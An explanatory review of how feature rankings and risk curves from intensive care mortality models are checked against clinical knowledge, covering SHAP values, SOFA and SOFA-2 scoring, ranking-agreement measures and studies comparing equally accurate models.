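# Checking explanations of intensive care models against clinical judgement and physiology

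## ICU prediction models, feature rankings and the clinical knowledge they are compared with

An intensive care prediction model is a computer program that takes measurements from a patient's record, such as blood pressure, blood tests and drug doses, and returns the probability of a later event, most often death. Researchers fit these models to the records of past patients with known outcomes. Doctors can follow each step of an older points score, but nobody can do that with several hundred decision trees or a neural network, so researchers usually publish an explanation alongside the accuracy figures. The explanation is often a feature ranking, which lists the model's inputs, or features, in order of how strongly each one affects the predictions.

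Doctors can compare a feature ranking with what they know. Many authors infer from a good match that the model deserves more trust, and that inference is at issue here. In *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs*, Cifci, Öney and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on American intensive care records to predict six outcomes. Age came first in the model's ranking, followed by the trend in blood sodium, the trend in creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and changes in the drugs that maintain blood pressure. The authors noted that this ranking fits established critical care knowledge and concluded, "Such validation strengthens model credibility".

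In the same paper's abstract, the authors rank lactate first, ahead of creatinine and the blood-pressure drugs, and call that list consistent with clinical understanding. In the results, lactate is not among the leading features they name, yet they again find strong alignment with clinical knowledge. Both lists would seem plausible to an intensive care doctor, who could not tell from medical knowledge alone which one describes the model.

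In *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, Nguyen and Mittal (2026) built two models for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and wrote that the patterns they found "reinforce the face validity" of both. Face validity means that something looks right to a person who knows the field. The mortality model did moderately well on a second set of records, with an AUROC of 0.743. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The length-of-stay model shows that a ranking can have face validity even when the model behind it has learned very little. It explained only 3.8% of the variation in how long patients stayed, and its predictions were off by 89 hours on average. Yet high temperature, early use of norepinephrine, old age, low urine output and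 low oxygen all went with longer predicted stays, as a clinician would expect.

Other authors state the claim more cautiously. *Early mortality risk prediction in critically ill patients with liver cancer* calls its feature ranking "clinically interpretable" because the top features represent recognisable kinds of illness. An Australian team used explanations partly to see whether its model's results matched existing medical knowledge, according to ICT&health's *Explainable AI improves ICU mortality risk prediction* (2026). That model's leading features were diagnoses such as hypertension and tumours. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, Yilmaz Başer, Evran and Cifci (2025) apply the idea to single patients. Their prototype dashboard shows each feature's contribution beside the risk estimate so that physicians can "understand the underlying rationale behind the prediction".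 This is a stronger claim than saying the features make medical sense, because it is true only if the explanation describes the model correctly.

### What the models predict, and from which records

ICU prediction models usually predict death in the unit or in hospital. Cifci and colleagues also predicted sepsis (organ failure from the body's response to an infection), acute kidney injury, respiratory failure that needs a ventilator, cardiac arrest and a stay of more than seven days. Other groups predict readmission after a patient leaves the unit. Many models use only the first 24 hours of data, so that the prediction comes early enough that it could still affect care.

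Two public American databases supply the records for much of this work. MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022, according to *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, and the older MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012. The eICU Collaborative Research Database came from a Philips telehealth programme and contains over 200,000 admissions to 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, according to Safaei, Safaei and colleagues (2022) in *E-CatBoost*.

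The choice of database affects how informative an accuracy test is. Nguyen and Mittal trained on MIMIC-IV, tested on MIMIC-III and cautioned that both come from the same hospital. The databases also overlap from 2008 to 2012, which makes the test easier than one on another hospital's data would have been.

Before training, researchers summarise each stay as a row of numbers. Nguyen and Mittal used 54 features, many of them extremes from the first day, such as the lowest blood pressure, the highest creatinine and the lowest oxygen saturation. They also included total urine output and yes-or-no entries for drugs. Summarising a stay this way discards a lot of information. For example, a lowest blood pressure of 54 mmHg produces the same entry whether it lasted two minutes or all night.

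Values are also missing from the rows, and not at random. Cifci and colleagues report that lactate and bilirubin are missing in more than 40% of cases in eICU, because doctors typically order them only when they suspect that an organ is failing. Liao and Aagaard (2025), in *Translating Machine Learning Interpretability into Clinical Insights for ICU Mortality Prediction*, show that eICU patients with every test on file are much sicker than the rest. Of the 130,810 patients in their dataset with missing values filled in by estimate, 5.58% died, compared with 23.65% of the 5,661 patients with complete records.

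Missing data can also affect which features a ranking includes. Safaei and colleagues dropped every feature with more than 30% of its values missing, which would exclude lactate if it were missing as often as Cifci and colleagues report. Their top features across diseases were age, heart rate, respiratory rate, urea and creatinine. Liao and Aagaard, using the same database, found lactate, arterial pH and body temperature among the recurring predictors. A doctor could defend either list, and part of the difference may come from the 30% cutoff.

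### From SHAP values to a feature ranking

An attribution is a number for how much one feature moved one prediction. Most of these rankings are based on attributions called SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divide the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features. The division follows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

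For a mortality model the sums usually run in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. Take a model whose average output is −2.2, equivalent to a risk of 10%. A patient has high lactate, low blood pressure and raised creatinine, with SHAP values of +0.9, +0.5 and +0.3. Then

$$-2.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 = -0.5$$

and log-odds of −0.5 convert to a risk of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%.

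The contributions add up only in log-odds. In the order above, the risk rises from 10% to 21%, then to 31%, then to 38%, so lactate, which comes first, seems to add 11 percentage points. If lactate is added last, it seems to add 18. A single SHAP value therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points of risk.

Where does the +0.9 come from? Write F for the full set of features and S for any subset that leaves out feature j. The SHAP value of j is

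$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f_{S \cup \{j\}}(x_{S \cup \{j\}}) - f_S(x_S)\Big]$$

The square bracket holds the change in the model's output when the value of feature j is added to the features in S. The patient's features can be revealed to the model one at a time in any order, and the fraction weights this change by the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in the prediction when feature j is revealed, over all possible orders.

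Three features can be added in six orders, few enough to check by hand. Suppose that high lactate alone adds 0.7 to the log-odds and low pressure alone adds 0.3, but the two together add 1.4, which is 0.4 more than their sum. Creatinine adds 0.3 regardless of which other features are present. Lactate adds 0.7 in the three orders where it comes before pressure and 1.1 in the other three, for an average of 0.9. Pressure adds 0.3 when it comes before lactate and 0.7 when it comes after, for an average of 0.5. The rule has split the extra 0.4 equally between lactate and pressure, so a reader who sees only "+0.9, +0.5, +0.3" cannot tell that the model responds to the combination.

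The formula is impractical to compute directly with realistic numbers of features. With 54 features, it requires 2^53 subsets, about nine quadrillion, for each feature. Software has shortcuts for models built from decision trees and uses approximations for others; Cifci and colleagues used GradientSHAP. A trained model also needs a value for every feature, so software usually replaces a "left out" feature with values from a background sample of other patients. This works less well when features are correlated.

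A ranking comes from repeating this calculation for many patients and averaging each feature's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. The table adds two invented patients to the one above.

| | Lactate | Blood pressure | Creatinine | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 38% |
| Patient B | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 4% |
| Patient C | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 15% |
| Average size | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |

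The ranking is lactate, creatinine, blood pressure. Averaging with the signs left in would give 0.1 for lactate, because its large push upwards in patient A and its pushes downwards in the other two nearly cancel. Dropping the signs prevents this, but the ranking then no longer shows whether high lactate raises or lowers the predicted risk. It also doesn't describe any particular patient. Patient A's own order is lactate, pressure, creatinine, and patient C's starts with creatinine. *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* warns readers about this difference when it plots individual patients beside its overall ranking, in which a coma score, age and platelet count lead.

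A ranking also does not show how close the features are to each other. In the results of Cifci and colleagues, the top three are nearly level, with average sizes of 0.31 for age, 0.28 for the sodium trend and 0.26 for the creatinine trend.

### What clinicians know about circulation, lungs and kidneys

The other side of the comparison is medical knowledge, and for these models most of it concerns failing organs.

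For the circulation, clinicians watch mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, which drives blood through the organs. They worry when it falls below about 65 to 70 mmHg. They measure lactate because it rises when tissues run short of oxygen, which can happen even at an acceptable pressure, though a failing liver can also raise it. They also check the dose of vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten the blood vessels. Pressure means little without the dose, since 72 mmHg on a large dose of norepinephrine is a worse sign than 68 on none. *The vasoactive-age adjusted sepsis-induced coagulopathy score* counts any vasopressor at admission as a marker that the circulation is still failing after adequate fluids. In Nguyen and Mittal's patients, norepinephrine use separated those who died from those who survived much better than pressure did. Norepinephrine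 was given to 42.8% of those who died and 16.2% of those who survived, while the median lowest pressure on the first day was 54 mmHg and 58 mmHg respectively.

Lung function also has to be judged alongside the breathing support a patient is receiving. The standard measure is the oxygenation ratio, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A healthy person on room air, which is 21% oxygen, has a ratio of roughly 450. A patient with an oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg has a ratio of 200 if breathing 40% oxygen, but 100 if breathing 80% oxygen, which indicates much worse lung function. Respiratory rate is an early warning sign in a patient who breathes unaided, but once a ventilator sets the rate, it mostly reflects the machine's settings, so clinicians first ask whether the patient is ventilated.

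Urine output, creatinine and urea all reflect kidney function, but they change at different speeds. Urine output can fall within hours of an injury, while creatinine may take a day or more to rise and starts lower in people with little muscle. Urea rises with kidney failure, but also with dehydration or bleeding in the gut, so a model that relies on urea could be tracking any of these.

Severity scores turn this knowledge into points. The most widely used score for organ failure is SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which a European consensus conference drew up in 1994. It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and clotting), for a total of 0 to 24. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues revised it in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025), using a panel of 60 experts and data on 3.34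 million admissions in nine countries. The next table compares the revised thresholds with the original ones from *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*. Drug doses are in micrograms per kilogram per minute and creatinine is in mg/dL.

| | 0 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulation, SOFA | pressure 70 or more | pressure under 70 | low-dose dopamine, or dobutamine | norepinephrine up to 0.1 | norepinephrine over 0.1 |
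| Circulation, SOFA-2 | pressure 70 or more, no drugs | pressure under 70, no drugs | norepinephrine plus epinephrine up to 0.2, or any other such drug | over 0.2 and up to 0.4 | over 0.4, or mechanical support |
| Lungs, SOFA | ratio over 400 | 400 or less | 300 or less | 200 or less, with breathing support | 100 or less, with breathing support |
| Lungs, SOFA-2 | ratio over 300 | 300 or less | 225 or less | 150 or less, with breathing support | 75 or less with breathing support, or blood oxygenation outside the body |
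| Kidneys, SOFA | creatinine under 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 3.4 | 3.5 to 4.9, or urine under 500 mL a day | 5.0 or more, or urine under 200 mL a day |
| Kidneys, SOFA-2 | creatinine up to 1.2 | up to 2.0, or low urine for 6 to 12 hours | up to 3.5, or low urine for 12 hours or more | over 3.5, or very low urine for 24 hours, or none for 12 | dialysis, or meets the criteria for it |

Both versions of SOFA score the circulation on blood pressure and vasopressor dose together, and any continuous vasopressor infusion scores higher than low pressure alone. Researchers who compute SOFA from records sometimes leave out the vasopressors. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* scored the circulation on pressure only, so a patient at 72 mmHg on a high dose of norepinephrine would get 0 points instead of the 4 given by the full score.

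The scoring thresholds changed substantially in SOFA-2. A ventilated patient with an oxygenation ratio of 200 and norepinephrine at 0.15 scores 3 for the respiratory system and 4 for the cardiovascular system under the old SOFA, but 2 for each under SOFA-2. Among the eICU patients whom Ranzani and colleagues could rescore, the total stayed the same for 49%, fell for 40% and rose for 11%.

The old SOFA score and the newer SOFA-2 each capture some severity that the other misses. In *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026) studied 134,528 admissions to Japanese units and compared patients with identical SOFA-2 totals. Of those whose old SOFA was at least two points higher than their SOFA-2, 9.0% died in the unit, compared with 5.0% of those whose old SOFA was at least two points lower. When the researchers matched patients on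 the old score, those with a higher SOFA-2 were likewise more likely to die. A model whose explanation "agrees with SOFA" therefore agrees with thresholds that one committee set and has since changed.

SOFA's designers also meant it to describe organ dysfunction, not to predict death, and its link with mortality emerged later (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025, *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*). Ranzani and colleagues kept to that purpose, and their protocol ranked clinical meaning above predictive power where the data conflicted with expert consensus. White blood cell counts had a clear U-shaped relation with mortality, but the panel left the immune system out because the candidate score did not capture immune failure well enough.

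The Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) was designed for prediction. APACHE II takes the worst values of twelve physiological measurements in the first 24 hours and adds points for age and chronic illness. The later APACHE IV uses regression equations that include the diagnosis. Newer models also use these scores as inputs. In *Personalized sepsis mortality prediction*, the leading features are mechanical ventilation, vasopressor use and the APACHE II score. In *Development of an interpretable machine learning model for predicting in-hospital mortality*, APACHE II ranks fourth, behind the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, urea and age, and SOFA ranks lower. Clinicians will naturally find such a ranking sensible, but some of that agreement was present before training because clinicians chose what goes into APACHE.

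KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international guideline body, has a separate standard for the kidneys. Its 2012 criteria diagnose acute kidney injury when creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within seven days, or when urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour for six hours. Stage 2 begins at twice the baseline creatinine, and stage 3 begins at three times the baseline, at 4.0 mg/dL or at the start of dialysis. SOFA scores the level of creatinine rather than its change, so the two standards can disagree. A patient whose creatinine rises from 0.6 to 1.1 mg/dL has stage 1 kidney injury but no SOFA points, while a patient with long-standing kidney disease and a steady 3.0 mg/dL has 2 SOFA points but no acute injury. A model that uses the highest creatinine of the first day can therefore match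 SOFA but miss acute kidney injury as KDIGO defines it. For urine output, SOFA-2 now uses the same cut-offs (0.5 and 0.3 mL per kilogram per hour) and durations as the KDIGO stages.

None of these scores ranks individual measurements by importance. SOFA gives every organ the same maximum of four points, and neither version of SOFA includes lactate, which tops many published rankings. Researchers who want to compare a model's ranking with clinical knowledge therefore need another source for the clinical ranking, and they usually ask clinicians.

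### Measuring how far two rankings agree

The match between two feature rankings can be measured in several ways. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses six measures, including three common ones, to compare one explanation method with another. The same calculations work equally well for comparing a model's ranking with a doctor's.

Top-k overlap, also called feature agreement, is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. Order within the lists does not count. Sign agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if both sides agree on whether it raises or lowers the risk. The formula in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also divides this count by k, so sign agreement can never exceed overlap. Sign agreement requires signed attributions, so it can't be calculated from a ranking by average size unless the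 directions are recorded separately.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole list. With n features and no ties, and d for the difference between a feature's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation coefficient runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and averages 0 for unrelated orders. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) used it instead of a measure that counts exact matches of position, because the coefficient covers all the features.

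Suppose a mortality model ranks its features as lactate, age, urea, coma score and blood pressure. An intensive care doctor ranks the same five as lactate, coma score, blood pressure, age and urea.

| Feature | Model's rank | Doctor's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Urea | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Coma score | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 3 | 4 |

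The squared differences sum to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96/120, or 0.2. The top-three lists share only lactate, an overlap of one in three. If high lactate moved the model's prediction towards a better outcome, the overlap would not change, but sign agreement would drop to zero. Because every feature on the model's list is sensible, a paper could still say that the model relies on "lactate, age and urea, in line with clinical knowledge" without any reviewer objecting.

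A reported overlap between two lists of top features means little unless the reader knows how many features were ranked. Two top-three lists from the same five features must share at least one, so one in three is the lowest possible score here, and two random orders would share 1.8 features on average. With 54 features, two random top-ten lists would share about 1.9 of their ten features, so an overlap of one in three would be better than chance.

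Spearman's measure can also compare a model's feature rankings with each other, rather than with a clinician's ranking. Cifci and colleagues recalculated their SHAP values with five random seeds and two sizes of background sample, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the resulting rankings. This shows that the calculation is stable, but the method could still repeat the same mistake every time.

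Agreement with a doctor measures whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that a clinician finds it medically sensible. A faithful explanation correctly reports what the model did, whether or not it seems sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes the same distinction for language software, and an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a model relies mostly on whether the patient came from another hospital. A faithful ranking puts that feature first, which looks odder to a clinician than an unfaithful ranking with lactate at the top. This is why *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls it "tempting yet dangerous" to check explanations against prior knowledge, which exists independently of the model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds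 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive users about how the model works. Asking users is enough to test plausibility, but faithfulness is harder to establish. Researchers studying language models still rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

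## Four mortality models with similar rankings and different risk curves

A feature ranking can look medically sound even when the model gets the direction of a top feature's effect wrong. In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) trained four models on the same patients and plotted risk curves, which show how each feature's contribution changes as the feature's value rises. The four rankings had a lot in common, but the risk curves differed, and several contradicted what the team called common medical theory.

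### One set of patients, four algorithms

The team selected adults from eICU who had a single intensive care stay of at least 24 hours, of whom 10.2% died in hospital. They trained the models on three quarters of these patients and tested them on the rest. The inputs were those of APACHE IV with small changes, such as body mass index in place of height and weight. For each vital sign and blood test, the models received only the "worst" value of the first 24 hours, the one furthest from a reference value. For example, with a reference of 37°C, if a patient's temperature ranged from 35.9°C to 39.2°C, the models received 39.2°C.

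The four algorithms predict mortality from these inputs in different ways. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a different sample of patients. Adaptive boosting grows trees one after another, and each new tree gives more weight to patients the earlier trees misclassified. Naive Bayes compares how common the patient's value for each feature is among those who died and those who survived, then combines the results as if the features were independent.

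| Model | AUROC | Effect of a high temperature | Effect of a low white cell count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | lowers risk | raises risk |
| Adaptive boosting | 0.863 | lowers risk | raises risk |
| APACHE IV | 0.860 | not examined | not examined |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | lowers risk | lowers risk |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | raises risk | raises risk very slightly |

Three of the new models separated survivors from non-survivors about as well as APACHE IV did. Naive Bayes was clearly worse, with a confidence interval (0.810 to 0.823) that did not overlap with any of the others'.

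All four models were poorly calibrated, meaning their predicted risks did not match actual death rates. When the random forest predicted a 60% risk, about 30% of patients died. Almost all the predictions from adaptive boosting lay between 0.48 and 0.51, although one patient in ten died. Its AUROC was still higher than that of APACHE IV, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. The team chose not to recalibrate the models so that the differences between them would be easier to see.

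### Temperature and white blood cells

The Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside measure of consciousness, came first in three of the four rankings. Age and mechanical ventilation ranked high in all four, and temperature was always among the top twelve features. The rankings differed somewhat, for example in the high place naive Bayes gave to carbon dioxide pressure, but an intensive care doctor would find little to object to in them.

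The temperature curves are harder to defend. In the random forest, adaptive boosting and logistic regression models, a temperature below about 36°C raised the predicted risk and a temperature above it lowered the risk, so even a high fever lowered it. Only the naive Bayes curve had the shape a clinician would expect. Temperatures between about 35.5°C and 38°C lowered the risk slightly, and the risk rose as the temperature moved further outside that range in either direction.

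One patient in the test set had a temperature of 40.6°C. In the logistic regression and random forest models, this fever was the second strongest contribution towards survival, after the patient's young age. In naive Bayes it was the strongest contribution towards death, which is medically more sensible. However, with a cut-off of 0.5, naive Bayes wrongly predicted that the patient would die, while logistic regression correctly predicted survival.

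The models show a similar split on white blood cell count. In medical theory, both extremes are bad signs, because a high count often indicates infection and a very low one can mean that the patient has little defence against it. In the logistic regression model, predicted risk rose with the count, so a low count lowered the predicted risk. The two tree-based models were closer to medical theory on this feature than logistic regression or naive Bayes, whose curve barely rose at the low end. For a second patient, who died, a low white cell count pushed the logistic regression prediction towards survival and the adaptive boosting prediction towards death. All four models correctly predicted this death, so an accuracy figure would not show the disagreement.

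### Why a straight line gets fever wrong

In logistic regression, the log-odds of death change by the same amount for every extra degree of temperature, so the predicted risk cannot fall over one temperature range and rise over another. Suppose that each of 1,000 patients has one of three temperatures, and that a logistic regression predicts death from temperature alone. The death rates are invented, and the last column shows the model's best fit.

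| Temperature | Patients | Share who die | Risk from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C | 100 | 30% | 20% |
| 37°C | 800 | 8% | 10.5% |
| 40°C | 100 | 15% | 5% |

The feverish patients die almost twice as often as those with a normal temperature, but the model predicts that they are half as likely to die. Cold patients die most often, so the best-fitting line slopes downwards as temperature rises and gives feverish patients the lowest risk.

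A ranking hides this problem because it ignores the signs of the SHAP values. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value has a simple form, which Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives as

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where w is the feature's weight and x̄ its average. (Stenwig and colleagues allowed for correlation between features in their calculation, but their logistic regression curves were still straight.) In the example, temperature has SHAP values of +0.77 at 34°C, 0 at 37°C and −0.77 at 40°C. Their average size over the 1,000 patients is 0.15. If the weight had the opposite sign, so that heat raised the risk and cold lowered it, the average size would still be 0.15. Temperature would hold the same place in both rankings.

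Checking the sign as well as the rank does not fully solve this, since a U-shaped feature has no single sign. Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, compare the curves themselves. Their profile disparity index is the share of a feature's range over which two curves run in different directions:

$$\mathrm{PDI} = \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn} g_1'(z) \neq \operatorname{sgn} g_2'(z)\big]\,dz$$

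Here g₁ and g₂ are the two models' curves, a and b are the ends of the range, and the bracket equals 1 wherever the slopes differ in sign. For temperatures from 32°C to 42°C, the index is 0.5 between a curve that falls throughout and a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at 37°C. The index does not depend on how many patients have each temperature, so a disagreement at 41.5°C, which very few patients have, counts as much as one at 38°C.

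Researchers can also fit a curved relationship with a linear model by cutting a feature into ranges and giving each range its own weight. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to build points scores from MIMIC-III. One of the scores gives no points for a highest temperature between about 37.1°C and 37.9°C, 3 points just below that range and 5 points above about 38.6°C. Fever is a minor item in the score (being over 80 adds 13 points), but it does raise the predicted risk. The paper's software produces many scores of nearly equal accuracy, so clinicians can pick the one that best fits medical knowledge. It can also force a feature's points to rise or fall steadily, though it cannot yet impose a U-shape.

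### How the algorithm shapes the curve

So the least accurate of the four models had the most physiological temperature curve. Stenwig and colleagues concluded that a better AUROC does not imply a better fit with medical theory, or the reverse. That seems right, but it would be generous to credit naive Bayes with having learned that fever is dangerous. For measurements such as temperature, naive Bayes usually fits one bell curve to the survivors and another to the patients who died. If the survivors have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and those who died have μ₁ and σ₁, a temperature of x adds this much to the log-odds of death:

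$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(x-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{(x-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}$$

When temperatures vary more among those who died, the first squared term outgrows the second at both extremes, so the curve is U-shaped. For example, with invented means of 36.8°C for survivors and 36.5°C for those who died, and standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.5, the contribution is +5.7 at 33°C, −0.5 at 37°C and +4.7 at 40.6°C. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, enough very cold patients among the dead would widen it on both sides and make fever look dangerous too, whether or not feverish patients died more often. The squared terms also let one extreme value outweigh all the other inputs. That may be why a high bilirubin level alone decided the naive Bayes prediction for the patient with the low white cell count.

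Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tested how much the algorithm affects the shape of the risk curves. They used generalised additive models, which fit one curve per feature and add up the heights. Because the curves are the model itself, differences between them cannot come from an approximate explanation method. On an older version of MIMIC, three such algorithms reached AUROCs of 0.834, 0.834 and 0.828 with visibly different curves. The team then kept the patients' real features but generated new outcomes from known curves. Algorithms tended to recover these curves best when the same kind of algorithm had generated them. Tree-based models produced a sudden jump in the blood pressure curve even where the true curve was smooth.

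Limits on the curves each algorithm can fit do not fully explain the 2022 results. Random forests and adaptive boosting can both produce a U-shaped risk curve, but they still linked high temperatures with survival. Stenwig and colleagues left the reasons to future work. Perhaps feverish patients in these records did survive more often, for instance because of their treatment. The curve would then describe the data correctly but be a poor guide to physiology. Not all intensive care records show this pattern, however. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), a flexible model trained on the older MIMIC data predicts higher risk as temperature moves away from normal in either direction.

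The team's data preparation may also have distorted the curves. The worst-value rule merges highs and lows into one feature, so a patient who was both cold and feverish on the first day appears as only one of the two. The team also filled in missing measurements with the average, which puts many patients at exactly the same value. Chang and colleagues show the effect of this in MIMIC data, where staff seldom measured the oxygenation ratio in healthier patients and the average, 332, replaced the missing values. Two of their models had a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. The third used smooth curves that could not drop so suddenly, and its curve was distorted between 300 and 600, so it underestimated the risk of patients in that range.

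The clinical side of the comparison also has weaknesses. The authors, one of whom works in an intensive care clinic, judged the curves against general medical knowledge, without a panel of clinicians to rate them. The one temperature curve that passed, from the naive Bayes model, has the least exact SHAP values. The software could calculate exact values for the tree-based and linear models, but the team had to approximate those for naive Bayes using 1,000 samples.

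### Patients whom all the models misclassify

Models that use features differently might fail on different patients. To see how much their failures differ, the same group ran a larger experiment, described in *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction* (Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues, 2023). They used logistic regression, adaptive boosting and XGBoost, another method that grows trees in sequence. They split the eICU patients at random into training and test sets 100 times and trained all three algorithms each time. Each patient was in the test set 25 times on average. The group counted a patient's prediction as settled if more than 90% of the predictions for that patient agreed.

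| Settled prediction and outcome | Share of patients | On a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, and the patient survived | 58.4% | 12% |
| Survival, but the patient died | 0.9% | 17% |
| No settled prediction | 22.5% | 36% |
| Death, but the patient survived | 11.3% | 61% |
| Death, and the patient died | 6.8% | 69% |

The models agreed on most patients, but many of their shared predictions were wrong. When they all predicted survival, only 1.6% of patients died, but when they all predicted death, 62% left hospital alive.

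The misclassified patients resembled others with the same prediction more than others with the same outcome. Patients who died unexpectedly had looked fairly healthy on their first day, and those who survived against the prediction had looked very ill. This makes errors harder to catch by reading explanations. A clinician who checks a false prediction of death will often find a ventilated patient with alarming measurements, so the explanation will seem reasonable.

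In the follow-up, the three algorithms shared two of their top five features, six of their top ten and eleven of their top fifteen. The authors took this as a sign that the shared features matter clinically. But the algorithms had the same inputs and the same filled-in values, so they could also share the same distortions. For example, intensive care staff closely watch the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, yet it made the top fifteen in only one model. It was missing for 73% of patients, and the authors suggest that such gaps may explain its low rank.

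A feature's rank also depends on how researchers divide up the features. In 2022 the coma scale was entered as one number and came first in three of four rankings. In 2023 the team entered its eye, verbal and motor parts separately, and age came first in all three models. In XGBoost the three parts accounted for 7.7%, 5.8% and 2.6% of the total contributions, against 9.6% for age. Their sum of 16.1% would probably put the coma scale back in first place, though it is slightly too high if one part sometimes raises the predicted risk while another lowers it. The team reported only the average sizes of contributions in 2023, not their direction, so the results don't show whether fever still lowered the predicted risk.

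### Later comparisons of equally accurate models

More recent studies have compared such models' predictions and rankings more than their risk curves. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five models on 4,377 covid-19 patients in Brazilian hospitals, not all of them in intensive care. Each model had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86. The five models were all correct for 66.5% of the test patients and all wrong for 11.5%, which resembles the shared errors in eICU. But their risk estimates for individual patients agreed only moderately, with R² values (the share of variation in one model's predictions that another's account for) between 0.56 and 0.80.

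Thackshanaramana B compared the SHAP rankings of five models for individual cases in which the models gave the same yes-or-no prediction, using 24 datasets from medicine and other fields. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 88% of the comparisons between a tree-based and a linear model, at least one of the top three features differed. These figures are for single cases, not for overall rankings.

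*Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) describes a method for studying the risk curves of all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. Intensive care researchers sometimes explain only the best model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026) trained five algorithms on 51,598 admissions from MIMIC-IV. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.803 and CatBoost, a similar method, had 0.801, a difference well within chance. They explained only XGBoost. The patient's last recorded temperature ranked fifth among its features, but the paper plots a full risk curve only for age.

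## Physicians inspect every part of a readmission model

Stenwig and colleagues could see that some of their fever curves looked wrong, but they could not remove them from a random forest. An explainable boosting machine consists entirely of risk curves, so individual curves can be removed. In 2022 a team at the University Hospital Münster in Germany built such a model to predict which patients would soon return to intensive care. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then inspected all 85 curves and deleted the ones they found unacceptable.

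### A model built from risk curves

Explainable boosting machines are generalised additive models, like those that Chang and colleagues tested, but they can also include terms for pairs of features. The predicted risk p follows from

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here β₀ is a constant, each f with one index is the curve for a single feature, and each f with two indices is the joint contribution of a pair of features. The software builds the curves from many small decision trees. It fits the single features first, then fits the pairs to the remaining error.

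Suppose the starting value is −2.8, which corresponds to a risk of 5.7%. A patient's age adds 0.3, the recent removal of a breathing tube adds 0.5 and a low oxygen saturation adds 0.2. The total is −1.8, a risk of 14%. If the physicians decide that the breathing-tube curve is unsound and delete it, the total drops to −2.3 and the risk to 9%. They can calculate the effect of the deletion for any patient in the same way.

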